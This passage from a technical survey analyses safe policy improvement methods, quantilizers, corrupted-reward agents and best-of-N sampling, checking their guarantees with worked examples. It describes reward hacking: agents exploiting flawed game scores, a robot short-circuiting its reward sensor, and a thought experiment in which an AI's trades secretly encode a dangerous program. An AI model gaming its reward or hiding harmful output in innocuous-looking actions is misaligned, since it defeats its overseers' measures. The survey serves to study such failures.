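The paper's first test problem is a grid of 25 squares with four actions and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so Vmax is 1. The discount factor is 0.95, the baseline's return is 0.4 and the best possible return is 0.6. Suppose the designers want 95 per cent confidence of losing no more than 0.1, which is half the gap between the baseline and the optimum. Leaving out G and solving the formula for N∧ gives

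N∧ = 32·Vmax² · log( 2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ ) / ( ζ²·(1 − γ)² ) = 32 × 25.6 / (0.01 × 0.0025) ≈ 33 million

Each state-action pair would need 33 million visits before SPIBB could change its probability. Reaching that count for all 100 pairs on the five-by-five grid would take more than three billion recorded moves, even if the visits were spread evenly.

Doubling the margin ζ divides the required number of visits per pair by four. But returns on this grid cannot be negative, so the most a policy can lose relative to the baseline is the baseline's own return of 0.4, and even a guarantee of ζ = 0.4 requires about two million visits per pair. With fewer visits, and leaving G aside, the theorem does not rule out any possible loss. Greater confidence adds much less to the requirement, since lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.005 raises it by only 9 per cent.

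The experiments used far smaller thresholds, such as 10 and 20. At N∧ = 20, the first term of the formula is 128, although every return in the problem lies between 0 and 1.

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, did a similar calculation for the Wet Chicken problem. A boat on a river of 25 squares gets more reward the closer it drifts to a waterfall, but returns to the start if it goes over. They asked for a guarantee that the return would fall no more than 8 below the baseline's 29.5. The formula required N∧ = 1,832,114, whereas the threshold that had performed best on the same river was 7. They left SPIBB out of their test of the guarantees because it would have returned the baseline unless the dataset held far more than ten million observations.

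The theorem therefore explains why copying the baseline should help, but it gives no useful guarantee at the settings people choose, so the case for using SPIBB in practice depends on experimental results.

### Experiments with SPIBB

On the grid, a move goes in the intended direction 75 per cent of the time, to each side 10 per cent, and backwards 5 per cent. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets of each size, from 10 to 10,000 recorded episodes. They trained a policy on each dataset with every algorithm and calculated the policy's true return. They report the average return and the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average return over the worst runs. The 1% CVaR is the average over the worst 1,000 of the 100,000 runs.

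Basic RL improved on the baseline on average, but it produced disastrous policies fairly often, even from large datasets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared in the data only once or twice. Thomas and colleagues' method was nearly safe, but its policies stayed well short of the optimum. RaMDP, tuned to κ = 0.003, tied with relaxed SPIBB for the best average, but its worst runs on small datasets were catastrophic. Relaxed SPIBB's 1% CVaR stayed above the baseline throughout. Standard SPIBB did slightly worse, falling a little below the baseline only with low thresholds and ten-episode datasets. With N∧ = 20, both versions of SPIBB were safe and came close to the optimum on large datasets.

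The proof assumes that the baseline collected the data. To test how much this matters, the same team collected data with a policy that moved at random, while SPIBB still copied the original baseline. Both versions of SPIBB still beat the other methods, but they were not completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and datasets of 20 episodes or fewer. Basic RL improved greatly and became safe at 100 episodes, because random moves leave few actions out of the data.

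A second set of experiments varied the quality of the baseline. It used randomly generated environments with 50 states (25 according to the paper's appendix) and four actions, each leading to four possible next states. The baseline's return was a chosen fraction of the way from a random policy's return to the optimal return. When that fraction was 0.1, almost any change was an improvement. Basic RL and RaMDP did best, even in their worst runs, and SPIBB was too conservative on small datasets.

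With the fraction at 0.9, there was much more to lose. The four leading methods had similar average results, with relaxed SPIBB ahead, but Laroche and colleagues judge only the two SPIBB versions to be safe on the 1% CVaR. "Safe" here allows some loss, since they still count a shortfall of half the distance between the baseline and the optimum as good, and they point out that the theorem predicts some loss. That distance is small for such a strong baseline, so the judgement is reasonable, but the theorem's limit on the loss, leaving G aside, is thousands of times larger.

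The third test used a simulated helicopter whose position and velocity are continuous. No state recurs exactly, so SPIBB cannot count visits. SPIBB-DQN, a version that estimates action values with a neural network, replaces the count with a *pseudo-count*, which adds up how close the current state is to each recorded state where the same action was taken. The reward is between −1 and 10 depending on where the helicopter leaves the area, and −1 if it goes too fast. The baseline was a partly trained network.

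Across 300 runs at each of three dataset sizes, from 10,000 to 30,000 transitions, the ordinary deep-learning method (DQN) did worse than the baseline on average and had the worst possible 10% CVaR. SPIBB-DQN improved the average at every threshold from 1 upwards, and the 10% CVaR at thresholds of 8 and above. Its advantage shrank when the experimenters removed the random noise from the helicopter's motion. No theorem covers SPIBB-DQN, because the proof needs actual counts and a finite number of states.

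Simão and colleagues later ran the same task on 1,000 datasets of 10,000 transitions each. The baseline earned 2.27 on average and SPIBB earned 3.34. Only 1 per cent of SPIBB's policies earned less than 2.39, so about 99 per cent beat the baseline's average. RaMDP averaged 3.16, but 1 per cent of its policies earned less than 0.23. A refined version of DQN averaged 0.25, and 1 per cent of its policies earned less than −1.00.

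All these tasks are simulations, so the experimenters could compare thresholds using the true return of each policy. A hospital with only records could not choose N∧ this way.

### Soft-SPIBB and its corrected proof

SPIBB treats a pair with 19 visits as unknown and one with 20 as known. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with an error budget. In every state s the new policy must satisfy

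Σ e(s,a) · |π(a|s) − b(a|s)| ≤ ε

where the sum runs over the actions, and e(s,a) is an error limit that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as visits to the pair accumulate. Any probability may change, but changes to poorly documented actions use up the budget faster. If two actions have error limits of 0.1 and 0.4, moving a probability p from one to the other costs 0.5p, so a budget of 0.1 allows a shift of 0.2.

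The paper describes Soft-SPIBB as provably safe and gives two theorems. The first applies only to policies that are at least as good as the baseline in every state, judged by the baseline's action values in the estimated model. Soft-SPIBB is guaranteed to produce such a policy only if it stops after one round of improvement. The second theorem drops this condition but assumes that uncertainty grows slowly along a path. On average, the error limit of the next state-action pair must be at most κ times that of the current one, for some constant κ below 1/γ. With γ = 0.95, the limit can grow by at most about 5 per cent per step on average.

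Scholl and colleagues showed that a simple environment violates this assumption. A single action leads from the starting state to one of n end states with equal probability. Suppose the data contain 100 visits to the start and 25 to each of four end states. The error limit is proportional to 1/√100 = 0.1 at the start and 1/√25 = 0.2 at the end states, so it doubles in a single step. With n end states, the average limit across them is at least √n times the limit at the start, and it is larger if the visits are split unevenly. For any discount factor above about 0.71, two end states are enough to violate the assumption.

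The example is artificial, but data become sparse in the same way wherever paths branch. Scholl and colleagues checked the random environments from the earlier experiments and found no case with a discount factor above 0.6 in which the assumption held for every pair. The theorem is valid, but its premise is hardly ever true, so Soft-SPIBB is left without a guarantee. This does not affect its good experimental results.

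Their repair goes back to the first theorem, which had a fault of its own. Its proof applies a standard inequality for averages of independent observations to action values calculated from the estimated model, and those are not such averages. Scholl and colleagues instead estimate the value of an action under the baseline by averaging the returns that actually followed it in the records. They then add a constraint to Soft-SPIBB: in every state, the new policy's average action value, according to these estimates, must be at least as high as the baseline's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss from any starting state is then at most

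ε·Gmax/(1 − γ)

where Gmax is a limit on the size of any observed return.

The proof writes the difference in return between the new policy π and the baseline b as a sum over states. Each state contributes the new policy's discounted number of visits to it, multiplied by the sum over actions of (π(a|s) − b(a|s)) times the action's true value under the baseline. That true value is the estimate plus an error. The estimates contribute zero or more because of the added constraint, and the errors reduce the sum by at most ε·Gmax per visit because of the budget. The discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), which gives the result. The method estimates one number per state-action pair instead of a distribution over next states, so the factor 2^|S| disappears from the error bound. However, the returns must be independent of one another, and returns from overlapping stretches of the same episode are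 not.

On Wet Chicken, Gmax is 40 and 1/(1 − γ) is 20, so a budget of ε = 0.01 guarantees a loss of no more than 8. The repaired algorithm can learn something under this guarantee, but slowly:

| Recorded steps | Guaranteed return | 1% CVaR, standard error limit | 1% CVaR, variance-based limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21.5 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| 100,000 | 21.5 | 30.4 | 30.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 21.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |

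The baseline earns 29.5 and the best possible policy 43.1. The last column uses a tighter error bound that accounts for how much the observed returns vary. The parameters allowed the guarantee to fail in 1 per cent of runs, but it held in all 10,000, which suggests that the bounds are still looser than they need to be.

In a separate comparison, Scholl and colleagues tuned every method purely for performance. The best settings for the repaired algorithm on the river were ε = 1 and δ = 1. A δ of 1 means no confidence, and the formula would then permit a loss of 800 on a river where returns range from 0 to 80. The strongest member of the SPIBB family was another relaxed variant, which counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget. Like the original relaxed variant, it has no proof. Across both test problems, methods that penalize uncertain actions had better averages,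 while methods that restrict the policy did better in the worst 1 per cent of runs when data were scarce.

### When the baseline is unknown

SPIBB has to copy the baseline's probabilities, which the hospital does not know. Simão and colleagues estimate it from the same records. The estimated probability of an action in a state is the fraction of visits to that state in which the baseline took it, and in states that never occur in the data, all actions are equally likely. Their theorem adds a term to the margin:

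extra loss = (2·Rmax/(1 − γ)) · √( (3·|S|·|A| + 4·log(1/δ′)) / (2n) )

Rmax is the largest possible reward, n is the number of recorded episodes, and the chance of failure rises from δ to δ + 2δ′. The term depends on the number of episodes rather than steps because later steps in an episode depend on earlier ones. A few very long episodes therefore provide little information about the baseline's overall behaviour.

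No choice of N∧ can reduce this term. If it could, someone with an empty dataset could pretend that an optimal policy had produced it and claim a guarantee relative to that policy. For the 25-square grid with 10,000 episodes and δ′ = 0.025, the extra loss is about 5, again on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 25 million episodes. The proof is also informal in places. It applies the original guarantee to a baseline fitted to the data, and it argues in words that the overlap between the two can only help.

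The experiments are much more encouraging. In random environments with a strong baseline, SPIBB did slightly better on average with the estimated baseline than with the true one. Simão and colleagues suggest that chance variation in the estimate sometimes gives good actions extra probability, and that when it favours bad actions, the algorithm can often avoid the state where this happens. When there were few episodes, the worst 1 per cent of results were worse with the estimated baseline.

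On the helicopter task they tried two estimates, one from a neural network trained to predict the baseline's actions and one from pseudo-counts. With 10,000 transitions, the average returns were as follows, with the level that 99 per cent of policies exceeded in brackets:

| Baseline supplied | Baseline alone | SPIBB | Soft-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|
| True baseline | 2.27 (2.18) | 3.34 (2.39) | 3.54 (2.82) |
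| Neural-network estimate | 1.88 (1.34) | 2.97 (2.15) | 3.30 (2.47) |
| Pseudo-count estimate | 1.26 (1.14) | 2.75 (1.75) | 3.45 (2.09) |

Both estimates were clearly worse policies than the true baseline, yet Soft-SPIBB performed only slightly worse when it used them. With only 3,000 transitions, SPIBB with an estimated baseline at best matched the true baseline, averaging 2.29 and 2.23. Soft-SPIBB still improved on the true baseline, averaging 2.48 and 2.66, but its worst results were well below the baseline's.

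### Known structure and shields

Two recent papers add outside knowledge to the data. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) uses the fact that different parts of an environment often follow the same probabilities. For example, a robot's component may fail at the same rate in many situations, and a floor may be equally slippery everywhere. If the designers know which state-action pairs share the same probabilities, the algorithm can pool their counts without knowing the probabilities themselves. On the 25-square grid, the nine squares away from the walls have 36 state-action pairs with the same pattern of slips. Ten visits to each pair would give every pair a pooled count of 360.

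The algorithm also removes some actions before looking at any data. For each action, it computes the highest return possible if every chance event went well and the lowest if every one went badly. An action whose best case is worse than another's worst case can never be the right choice, so SPIBB doesn't need to learn about it. A slower method, which directly analyzes the formulas for the shared probabilities, can rule out more actions.

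Engelen and colleagues report that these techniques together improve data efficiency by "multiple orders of magnitude" with the same guarantee, but the gain depends on the assumed structure being right. If the designers wrongly believe that two floors are equally slippery, the pooled estimate will be wrong for both and the guarantee will no longer hold.

Improving only the statistical bound helps less. The same paper restates an earlier refinement of SPIBB's bound that replaces the factor 2^|S| with one that grows only with the square of the number of states. The printed formula omits a square on ζ. With the square restored, the refinement reduces the requirement for the 25-square grid from about 33 million visits per pair to about 18 million.

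Galesloot and colleagues address the other weakness they identified in SPIBB, that a policy can be no worse than the baseline and still be dangerous. Their method adds a *shield*, which removes dangerous actions before the optimizer can choose them. The algorithm uses the records to calculate an interval for each transition probability, wide enough that, with high probability, every interval contains the true value. An estimate based on 200 visits might have a margin of 0.14 on either side. The algorithm then calculates each action's chance of reaching a target state without first entering an unsafe one, using the least favourable values in the intervals. It forbids actions for which this chance is below a chosen level and runs SPIBB on the rest.

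In most cases across four benchmarks, the shield prevented unsafe policies and raised both average and worst-case returns, with the largest gains on small datasets. The shield does not lower the count that SPIBB's theorem requires. It needs a list of the unsafe states and a list of the possible transitions, and the hospital could use it to guard against kidney damage only if its records included the state of the kidneys. The shield applies the required safety level separately at each state and ignores risks already taken, so a policy could pass the test at every step and still have a lower overall chance of staying safe than the chosen level.

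## What happens to each guarantee over many decisions

As with the shield, a quantilizer's limit can hold at every step but fail for the sequence as a whole. Taylor showed this with two games. In each, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and wins that amount, and the baseline picks uniformly at random from that range.

If a quantilizer with q = 0.125 treats the games separately, it names a number above 0.875 in each, which the baseline does in both games only one time in 64. If it treats them as a pair, it ranks the possible pairs by their total and picks from the top eighth, which are the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Suppose all the hidden cost lies in pairs where both numbers exceed 0.875. Quantilizing the games separately then multiplies the baseline's expected cost by 64, while quantilizing the pair multiplies it by 8.

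Over T separate choices, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most (1/q)^T times the baseline's. With q = 0.1, that is a factor of 1,000 after three choices and 10 billion after ten. To keep a tenfold limit over 100 choices, 1/q can be at most 10^(1/100), or about 1.023. The quantilizer then needs a q of at least about 0.977, so it can discard only the worst 2.3 per cent of the baseline's options at each choice.

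If each choice earns a score spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the scores add up, the options over 100 choices compare as follows:

| Method | Limit on the cost multiple | Average score per choice |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 0.500 |
| Quantilize each choice at q = 0.977 | 10 | 0.511 |
| Quantilize the whole sequence at q = 0.1 | 10 | 0.551 |
| Quantilize each choice at q = 0.1 | 10^100 | 0.950 |

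Under the same limit, quantilizing the whole sequence gains over four times as much as quantilizing each choice separately. The designers could approximate it by drawing ten complete plans from the baseline and keeping the best, but they would need a way to score a complete plan before carrying it out. The gain per choice still shrinks in proportion to 1/√T as the number of choices, T, grows, so a tenfold limit that allows a large improvement in one decision allows very little in each of a hundred.

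### Additive costs and the trading example

Repeated quantilization is much safer if the total cost is the sum of separate costs, one for each choice. The single-decision bound then limits each cost to 1/q times its baseline value, so the total is also at most 1/q times its baseline value, however many choices there are.

In the hospital, the doctors give the high dose one time in twenty, and software that quantilizes each hourly dose at q = 0.1 gives it half the time. If every high dose does a fixed amount of damage, the software's expected damage is ten times the doctors', whether treatment lasts a day or a month. But suppose the kidneys recover from one or two high doses and fail after three in a row. If the doses are independent, the doctors give three high doses in one of every 8,000 three-hour treatments, and the software does so in one of every eight, so its expected damage is a thousand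 times the doctors'. In general, if each part of the cost depends on at most three choices, quantilizing can multiply the expected cost by at most (1/q)³.

Taylor's stock-trading thought experiment shows that the additive assumption can fail badly. Every minute, an AI system buys or sells one share of Google, while the baseline buys half the time and sells half the time. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale. After a million trades, it runs the resulting file as a program. The system could choose its trades so that the file contains the source code of a dangerous AI.

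Each of those trades is ordinary. The baseline would make it with probability one half, so the density ratio is 2, and anyone who assumed additive costs would conclude that the system was at most twice as costly as the baseline. But the density ratio of the whole sequence is 2 to the power of a million. Taylor adds that quantilizing each trade independently would not produce this program, because nothing in the proxy favours it. However, a limit based on additive costs would permit a system that did produce it. She leaves open whether some intermediate condition could allow independent quantilization and still rule out the harmful sequence.

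### Choosing once and staying

A system can avoid multiplying density ratios by making one random choice and keeping to it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) presents an agent that does this, designed for environments where the observed reward is false in some states. For example, a house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading.

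The agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those whose observed reward is at least a threshold θ, goes there, and stays. It treats all states as equally likely instead of starting from a trusted policy, so its safety depends on how many states are corrupt.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, at most a fraction f of the states are corrupt, and good states are plentiful, in the sense that for every θ at least a fraction 1 − θ of the states are worth θ or more. In the worst case, all the corrupt states pass the threshold and are really worth nothing. They make up at most f/(1 − θ) of the states that pass, so the expected true reward per step, once the agent has settled, is at least

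θ · (1 − f/(1 − θ))

The best threshold is θ = 1 − √f, which guarantees (1 − √f)². If one state in a thousand is corrupt (f = 0.001), the guarantee is about 0.94. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can get almost no true reward. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward can do just as badly, because it cannot tell from its data which states are corrupt.

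The theorem also assumes that the agent can stay in any state, which Everitt and colleagues say is rarely true outside toy problems. Usually an agent has to keep moving to collect reward, so it must choose among policies. Sampling evenly from the high-reward policies does not help if most of them collect their reward from the same corrupt state. The general version of the agent therefore samples only policies that collect their reward from separate sets of states, and it favours those with larger sets. This version also has a guarantee, but it is weak if the agent spends most of its time travelling. It is also impractical, because the agent must estimate the value of every fixed policy.

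The experiments used a grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9. Empty tiles were worth 0.1. After a million steps, the average true rewards over 100 runs were:

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizing, θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
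| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, got stuck on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agent did better in every case, but its results varied greatly between runs because an agent that draws the corrupt tile stays there for good. Choosing at random only once keeps the risk from multiplying, but it also means the agent can't correct a bad draw.

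In the row for one goal tile, the measured averages at θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.8 are too low for chance to explain if the agent sampled evenly. No tile has an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three thresholds admit the same two tiles, and sampling them evenly should give an average of about 0.45. The implemented agent apparently did not sample evenly, so these results are weaker evidence for the theorem than they appear. The theorem does not strictly apply here anyway, since at most four of the 25 tiles are good.

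### Limiting how often each state occurs

In *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, Kosoy (2018) completed another approach, *quantilal control*, which lets the agent keep making decisions throughout an episode. It assumes a finite MDP with known transition probabilities. Each state has an unknown penalty of zero or more, and the designers know only that the baseline's expected penalty is at most k.

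An additive penalty is not enough to justify quantilizing each action separately in an MDP, because earlier actions determine which states the agent reaches. If a penalized state lies at the end of three unusual choices, the agent can still reach it up to (1/q)³ times as often as the baseline. Quantilal control therefore compares how often the two policies visit each state. Let d_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. The policy maximizes

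(average reward under π) − k × (the largest value of d_π(s)/d_b(s) over all states)

This is Taylor's game with visits to states instead of single actions. The penalty term does not include the number of steps.

In the hospital example, suppose the state records all the doses so far and the ratio may not exceed 10. The doctors would give the high dose one time in twenty in the first hour, so the software can give it half the time. If it does, a high dose in the first hour uses up the whole allowance on that path, and the software can then give a second high dose no more often than the doctors would. Three high doses in a row are then at most ten times as common as under the doctors, compared with a thousand times under separate quantilization.

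Kosoy proved that an algorithm can compute such a policy exactly in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The policy can depend on the current state alone, but it usually has to be random, unlike an ordinary optimal policy.

However, the guarantee covers only harms that depend on the state as the designers have defined it. If the state in the trading example includes the file, the baseline almost never reaches a state containing the dangerous program, so the policy has to avoid such states. But a file of a million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible values, so even an algorithm that is efficient relative to the number of states is useless. If the designers leave the file out, the calculation is manageable but does not account for the harm.

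### The horizon in safe policy improvement

Quantilizer designers have to assume that costs are additive, whereas in safe policy improvement the return is by definition a discounted sum of rewards. This is why the safe policy improvement guarantee weakens more slowly over long episodes.

The margin in the SPIBB theorem is proportional to the effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, so the required number of visits is proportional to the square of the horizon. On the 25-square grid, raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 would lengthen the horizon from 20 steps to 100 and increase the requirement from about 33 million visits per pair to about 820 million.

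The data requirement grows faster when the agent can earn a reward at every step, because the largest possible return then also grows with the horizon. For the same absolute margin, the requirement would rise 625-fold instead of 25-fold. This growth is still polynomial, whereas a quantilizer's limit on the cost multiple grows exponentially with the number of choices. With q = 0.5, going from 20 choices to 100 raises that limit from about a million to about 10^30.

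Methods that reweight recorded sequences, like that of Thomas and colleagues, have variance that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Suppose the new policy quantilizes each of T independent choices, and the top fraction q ends exactly between two actions. A sequence recorded under the baseline then has a weight of (1/q)^T if every action in it falls in the top fraction, and zero otherwise. The weights have a mean of 1 and a variance of (1/q)^T − 1. The same factor, (1/q)^T, therefore limits a quantilizer's hidden cost and determines how much reweighting reduces the useful data.

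With q = 0.5 and 20 steps, only about one recorded sequence in a million has any weight, so a hospital with 10,000 sequences would probably have no usable ones. With a density ratio of 1.023 at each of 100 steps, one sequence in ten remains useful. So if a policy stays close enough to the baseline to limit hidden costs, the hospital can also evaluate it from its records.

### When each new policy becomes the baseline

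A hospital that succeeds once will want to repeat the process, collecting new records under the improved policy and using it as the next baseline. If each round of safe policy improvement has a margin of ζ and a failure probability of δ, then with probability at least 1 − nδ, the return after n rounds is at most nζ below the original baseline's.

With ζ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05 in each round, ten rounds could lower the average score by 5 points from the doctors' 5.6, and the hospital could be only 50 per cent confident that the loss was no larger. To limit the total loss to 0.5 with 95 per cent confidence, it would need ζ = 0.05 and δ = 0.005 in each round. The smaller ζ alone would make the number of visits SPIBB requires in each round 100 times as large.

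These are worst cases, and most rounds would probably improve the score. The hospital could stop the permitted losses from adding up by testing every policy against the same minimum return, as Thomas and colleagues' method allows, but the chances of failure would still accumulate. SPIBB may also reduce an action's probability to zero. The next records then contain no examples of that action, so later rounds that use only new records cannot restore it, even if the first round dropped it by mistake.

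Repeated quantilization multiplies the permitted cost instead. Taking the top half of a distribution, then the top half of the result, gives the top quarter of the original, and n rounds give a limit of (1/q)^n. In the hospital, with q = 0.5 in each round:

| Round | Share of high doses | Average score | Expected true cost | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (doctors) | 0.05 | 5.6 | 0.25 | 5.35 |
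| 1 | 0.10 | 6.2 | 0.50 | 5.70 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 6.4 | 1.00 | 5.40 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 6.8 | 2.00 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 7.6 | 4.00 | 3.60 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 8.0 | 5.00 | 3.00 |

The first round improves the real value. After that, the score keeps rising while the real value falls, and by the fifth round the quantilizer has become a maximizer. A developer who repeatedly trains a model on its own highest-scoring outputs runs the same risk. The hospital could safely adopt the new policy as a baseline only if it first measured the policy's kidney damage, and the quantilizer was supposed to make such measurements unnecessary.

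### Selecting whole trajectories

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) makes it possible to compare selection at different scales. It starts with recorded trajectories (the sequences of states and actions in each episode), some of which exceed a safety budget. The method scores each trajectory, keeps those above a threshold and trains a policy to imitate them. This resembles quantilizing whole sequences, with a learned safety score as the proxy. The method learns the score from comparisons of short clips and uses 200 labelled episodes to check the selection. If the check succeeds, it certifies, with a limited chance of error, that at most a chosen share of the selected trajectories are unsafe.

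The usual alternative gives more weight to individual actions that look safe. Haroon and Fleming prove that this can fail over long episodes, using the example of a corridor of T steps with a choice between a safe and a risky action at each step. In their simulation, a fifth of the trajectories come from an expert who is always safe, and the rest take the safe action 70 per cent of the time, so safe actions make up 76 per cent of the total. Even with 20 times the weight on safe actions, the imitating policy takes the safe action only 98.4 per cent of the time, and its chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a risky action is about one in six million. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would require a weight of about 3,000.

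Keeping only the completely safe trajectories solves the problem for trajectories of any length. They make up at least a fifth of the data, so selecting them makes no trajectory more than five times as likely. The expert's choices within a trajectory are correlated, and treating them as separate choices loses that correlation.

The result supports Taylor's point that the unit of selection matters. In Taylor's case, separate choices could make a harmful sequence much too common, whereas here separate weighting fails to make a safe sequence common enough. The required weight also grows only in proportion to T, not exponentially.

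The clearest experimental evidence comes from 15 simulated robot tasks. Policies that imitated whole trajectories known to be safe stayed within the budget on 12 tasks, while policies that imitated safe segments stayed within it on two. The new method also stayed within it on 12, but could certify its selection on only four.

The evidence against weighting individual actions is more mixed. Haroon and Fleming found that, on nine of the tasks, weighting by the exact cost at each step often failed badly, with a cost of 235 on one task where the budget was 20. But weighting by the learned score kept the cost within budget on seven of the nine, compared with eight for whole-trajectory selection. Some of those seven policies were safe mainly because they achieved very little. On one task the reward was 544, against 1,866 for whole-trajectory selection.

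A limit on whole trajectories also does not automatically carry over to the policy that imitates them. That policy chooses one action at a time and may combine parts of different trajectories in ways that never appeared in the data. On a swimming task, only 14.5 per cent of the selected trajectories were unsafe, but the resulting policy had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20.

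## Experiments with faulty proxies

In the 2019 experiments, Carey also selected whole trajectories and trained a policy to imitate them, but ranked the trajectories by a faulty proxy instead of a safety score. People played three computer games, Mountain Car, Hopper and Video Pinball. For each game, Carey gave the learning systems a score with a known flaw and used the true score only to judge the results.

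### Three games with flawed scores

In Mountain Car, a car starts between two hills and has to reach a finish line on the right-hand one. The true score falls by 1 at every time step, so finishing sooner gives a higher score. The proxy score rises at each step by an amount based on how far right the car is, so the car can keep adding to it by staying on the hill without finishing.

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forwards without falling over. Its true score is the distance it covers plus the time it stays up, and the proxy is its average forward lean at the ankle. Some forward lean is part of a good gait, and in the games people played, forward lean correlated with a higher true score.

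In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's own score. A player can trap the ball between the upper-right bumpers and keep it bouncing there indefinitely by nudging the table. The true score subtracts a penalty proportional to the time the ball spends there.

Carey recorded the 901 Mountain Car games himself. He and a student volunteer produced the 3,835 Hopper games in about four hours, although the paper's separate counts for the two players add up to 3,735. The 380 Video Pinball games came from a public dataset. He ranked the games by proxy score and, for each value of q, trained neural networks to predict the player's actions in the top fraction q. He also trained an imitator on all the games (q = 1) and a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy. The paper gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5 for q but reports results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.

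| Game | Proxy | Games recorded | What the proxy optimizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Position to the right | 901 | Stayed on the hill without finishing | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Forward lean | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, similar at larger q |
| Video Pinball | In-game score | 380 | Trapped the ball between the bumpers | Somewhat worse |

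In all three games the optimizer earned a high proxy score and a low true score, and the quantilizers beat it. But in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the imitator beat the quantilizers, so copying the players was enough to avoid the exploits. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", but this is true in all three games only if the quantilizers are compared with the optimizer alone.

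### Why the theorem did not predict the winner

Of the three games, the quantilizer's guarantee covers only Video Pinball, because that game's hidden penalty can only lower the true score. Yet quantilizing did not help, and the proxy score showed no clear trend as q fell. An exact quantilizer's average proxy score cannot fall as q shrinks, because it keeps only the higher-scoring part of the same distribution. The trained networks were therefore probably poor approximations of quantilizers, so the game is a poor test of the theorem.

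Carey names two likely sources of error. The system has only a sample of games from the baseline, and the network only approximates the distribution in the theorem. Both problems get worse as q shrinks, and better examples may not make up for having fewer of them. In Video Pinball, a 0.1-quantilizer learns from 38 games and a 0.01-quantilizer from about four, while the imitator learns from all 380.

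The Hopper policy departed from the theorem in another way. The players pressed keys that pushed each of three joints with a force of −1, 0 or 1. The networks estimated how likely each force was, and the policy applied the average. If the players pushed a joint forwards half the time and backwards half the time, the policy would apply no force, which the players may never have done in that position. The density ratio of such an action is unbounded, so the expected cost is too.

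The quantilizers nevertheless performed best on Hopper. Carey expected this because the games with the most forward lean also had higher true scores, so the 0.01-quantilizer was imitating better play. The experiment shows that mild selection on a proxy can work when the proxy is informative about ordinary behaviour. It does not test what happens when the baseline actions that score highest on the proxy are the harmful ones.

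### Best-of-N sampling and its density ratio

With language models, designers can skip the imitation step because they can draw as many samples as they like from the baseline. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores usually come from a *reward model*, a network trained to predict how good a response is.

Let u be the fraction of the baseline's responses that score no higher than a given response, so that u = 0.9 at the 90th percentile. The response can be any one of the N draws, and it wins if the other N − 1 all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Its density ratio is therefore

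N · u^(N−1)

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) gives the same formula. Since u is at most 1, the ratio never exceeds N, so best-of-N has the same cost bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

The winner's average percentile is the integral of u · N · u^(N−1) from 0 to 1, which is N/(N + 1). With evenly spread scores, best-of-ten therefore averages 10/11, or 0.909. This is below the 0.1-quantilizer's 0.95 because all ten draws miss the top tenth in 0.9^10, or 35 per cent, of cases. Best-of-N needs 19 draws to average 0.95, and its cap is then 19.

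Best-of-ten's density ratio reaches the cap of 10 only at the very top of the ranking. It is 9.1 at the 99th percentile and 3.9 at the 90th, whereas the quantilizer's is 10 throughout the top tenth. In the hospital, best-of-ten gives the high dose 40 per cent of the time and the 0.1-quantilizer 50 per cent. The average real value is 4.8 under best-of-ten and 4.5 under the quantilizer, both below the doctors' 5.35.

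The two methods also differ in their KL divergence from the baseline. According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), the divergence of best-of-N is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. For ten draws this bound is 1.40, compared with 2.30 for a 0.1-quantilizer. Best-of-ten therefore stays closer to the baseline by this measure, although both methods have the same worst-case limit on cost.

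### How quality falls as N grows

Suppose proxy scores run evenly from 0 to 1 and equal true value, except that the top 5 per cent of responses are worthless. A single draw is worth 0.45 on average. Best-of-N peaks at 0.62 with four draws, then falls to 0.43 with fourteen and 0.07 with fifty. The baseline's expected true cost is about 0.049, so the rule from Taylor's game sets q at √(2 × 0.049), or 0.31, and guarantees an expected value of at least 0.69. The quantilizer achieves only this minimum because all the cost lies at the top of the ranking. With q = 0.05, its expected value would be zero because it would sample only worthless responses.

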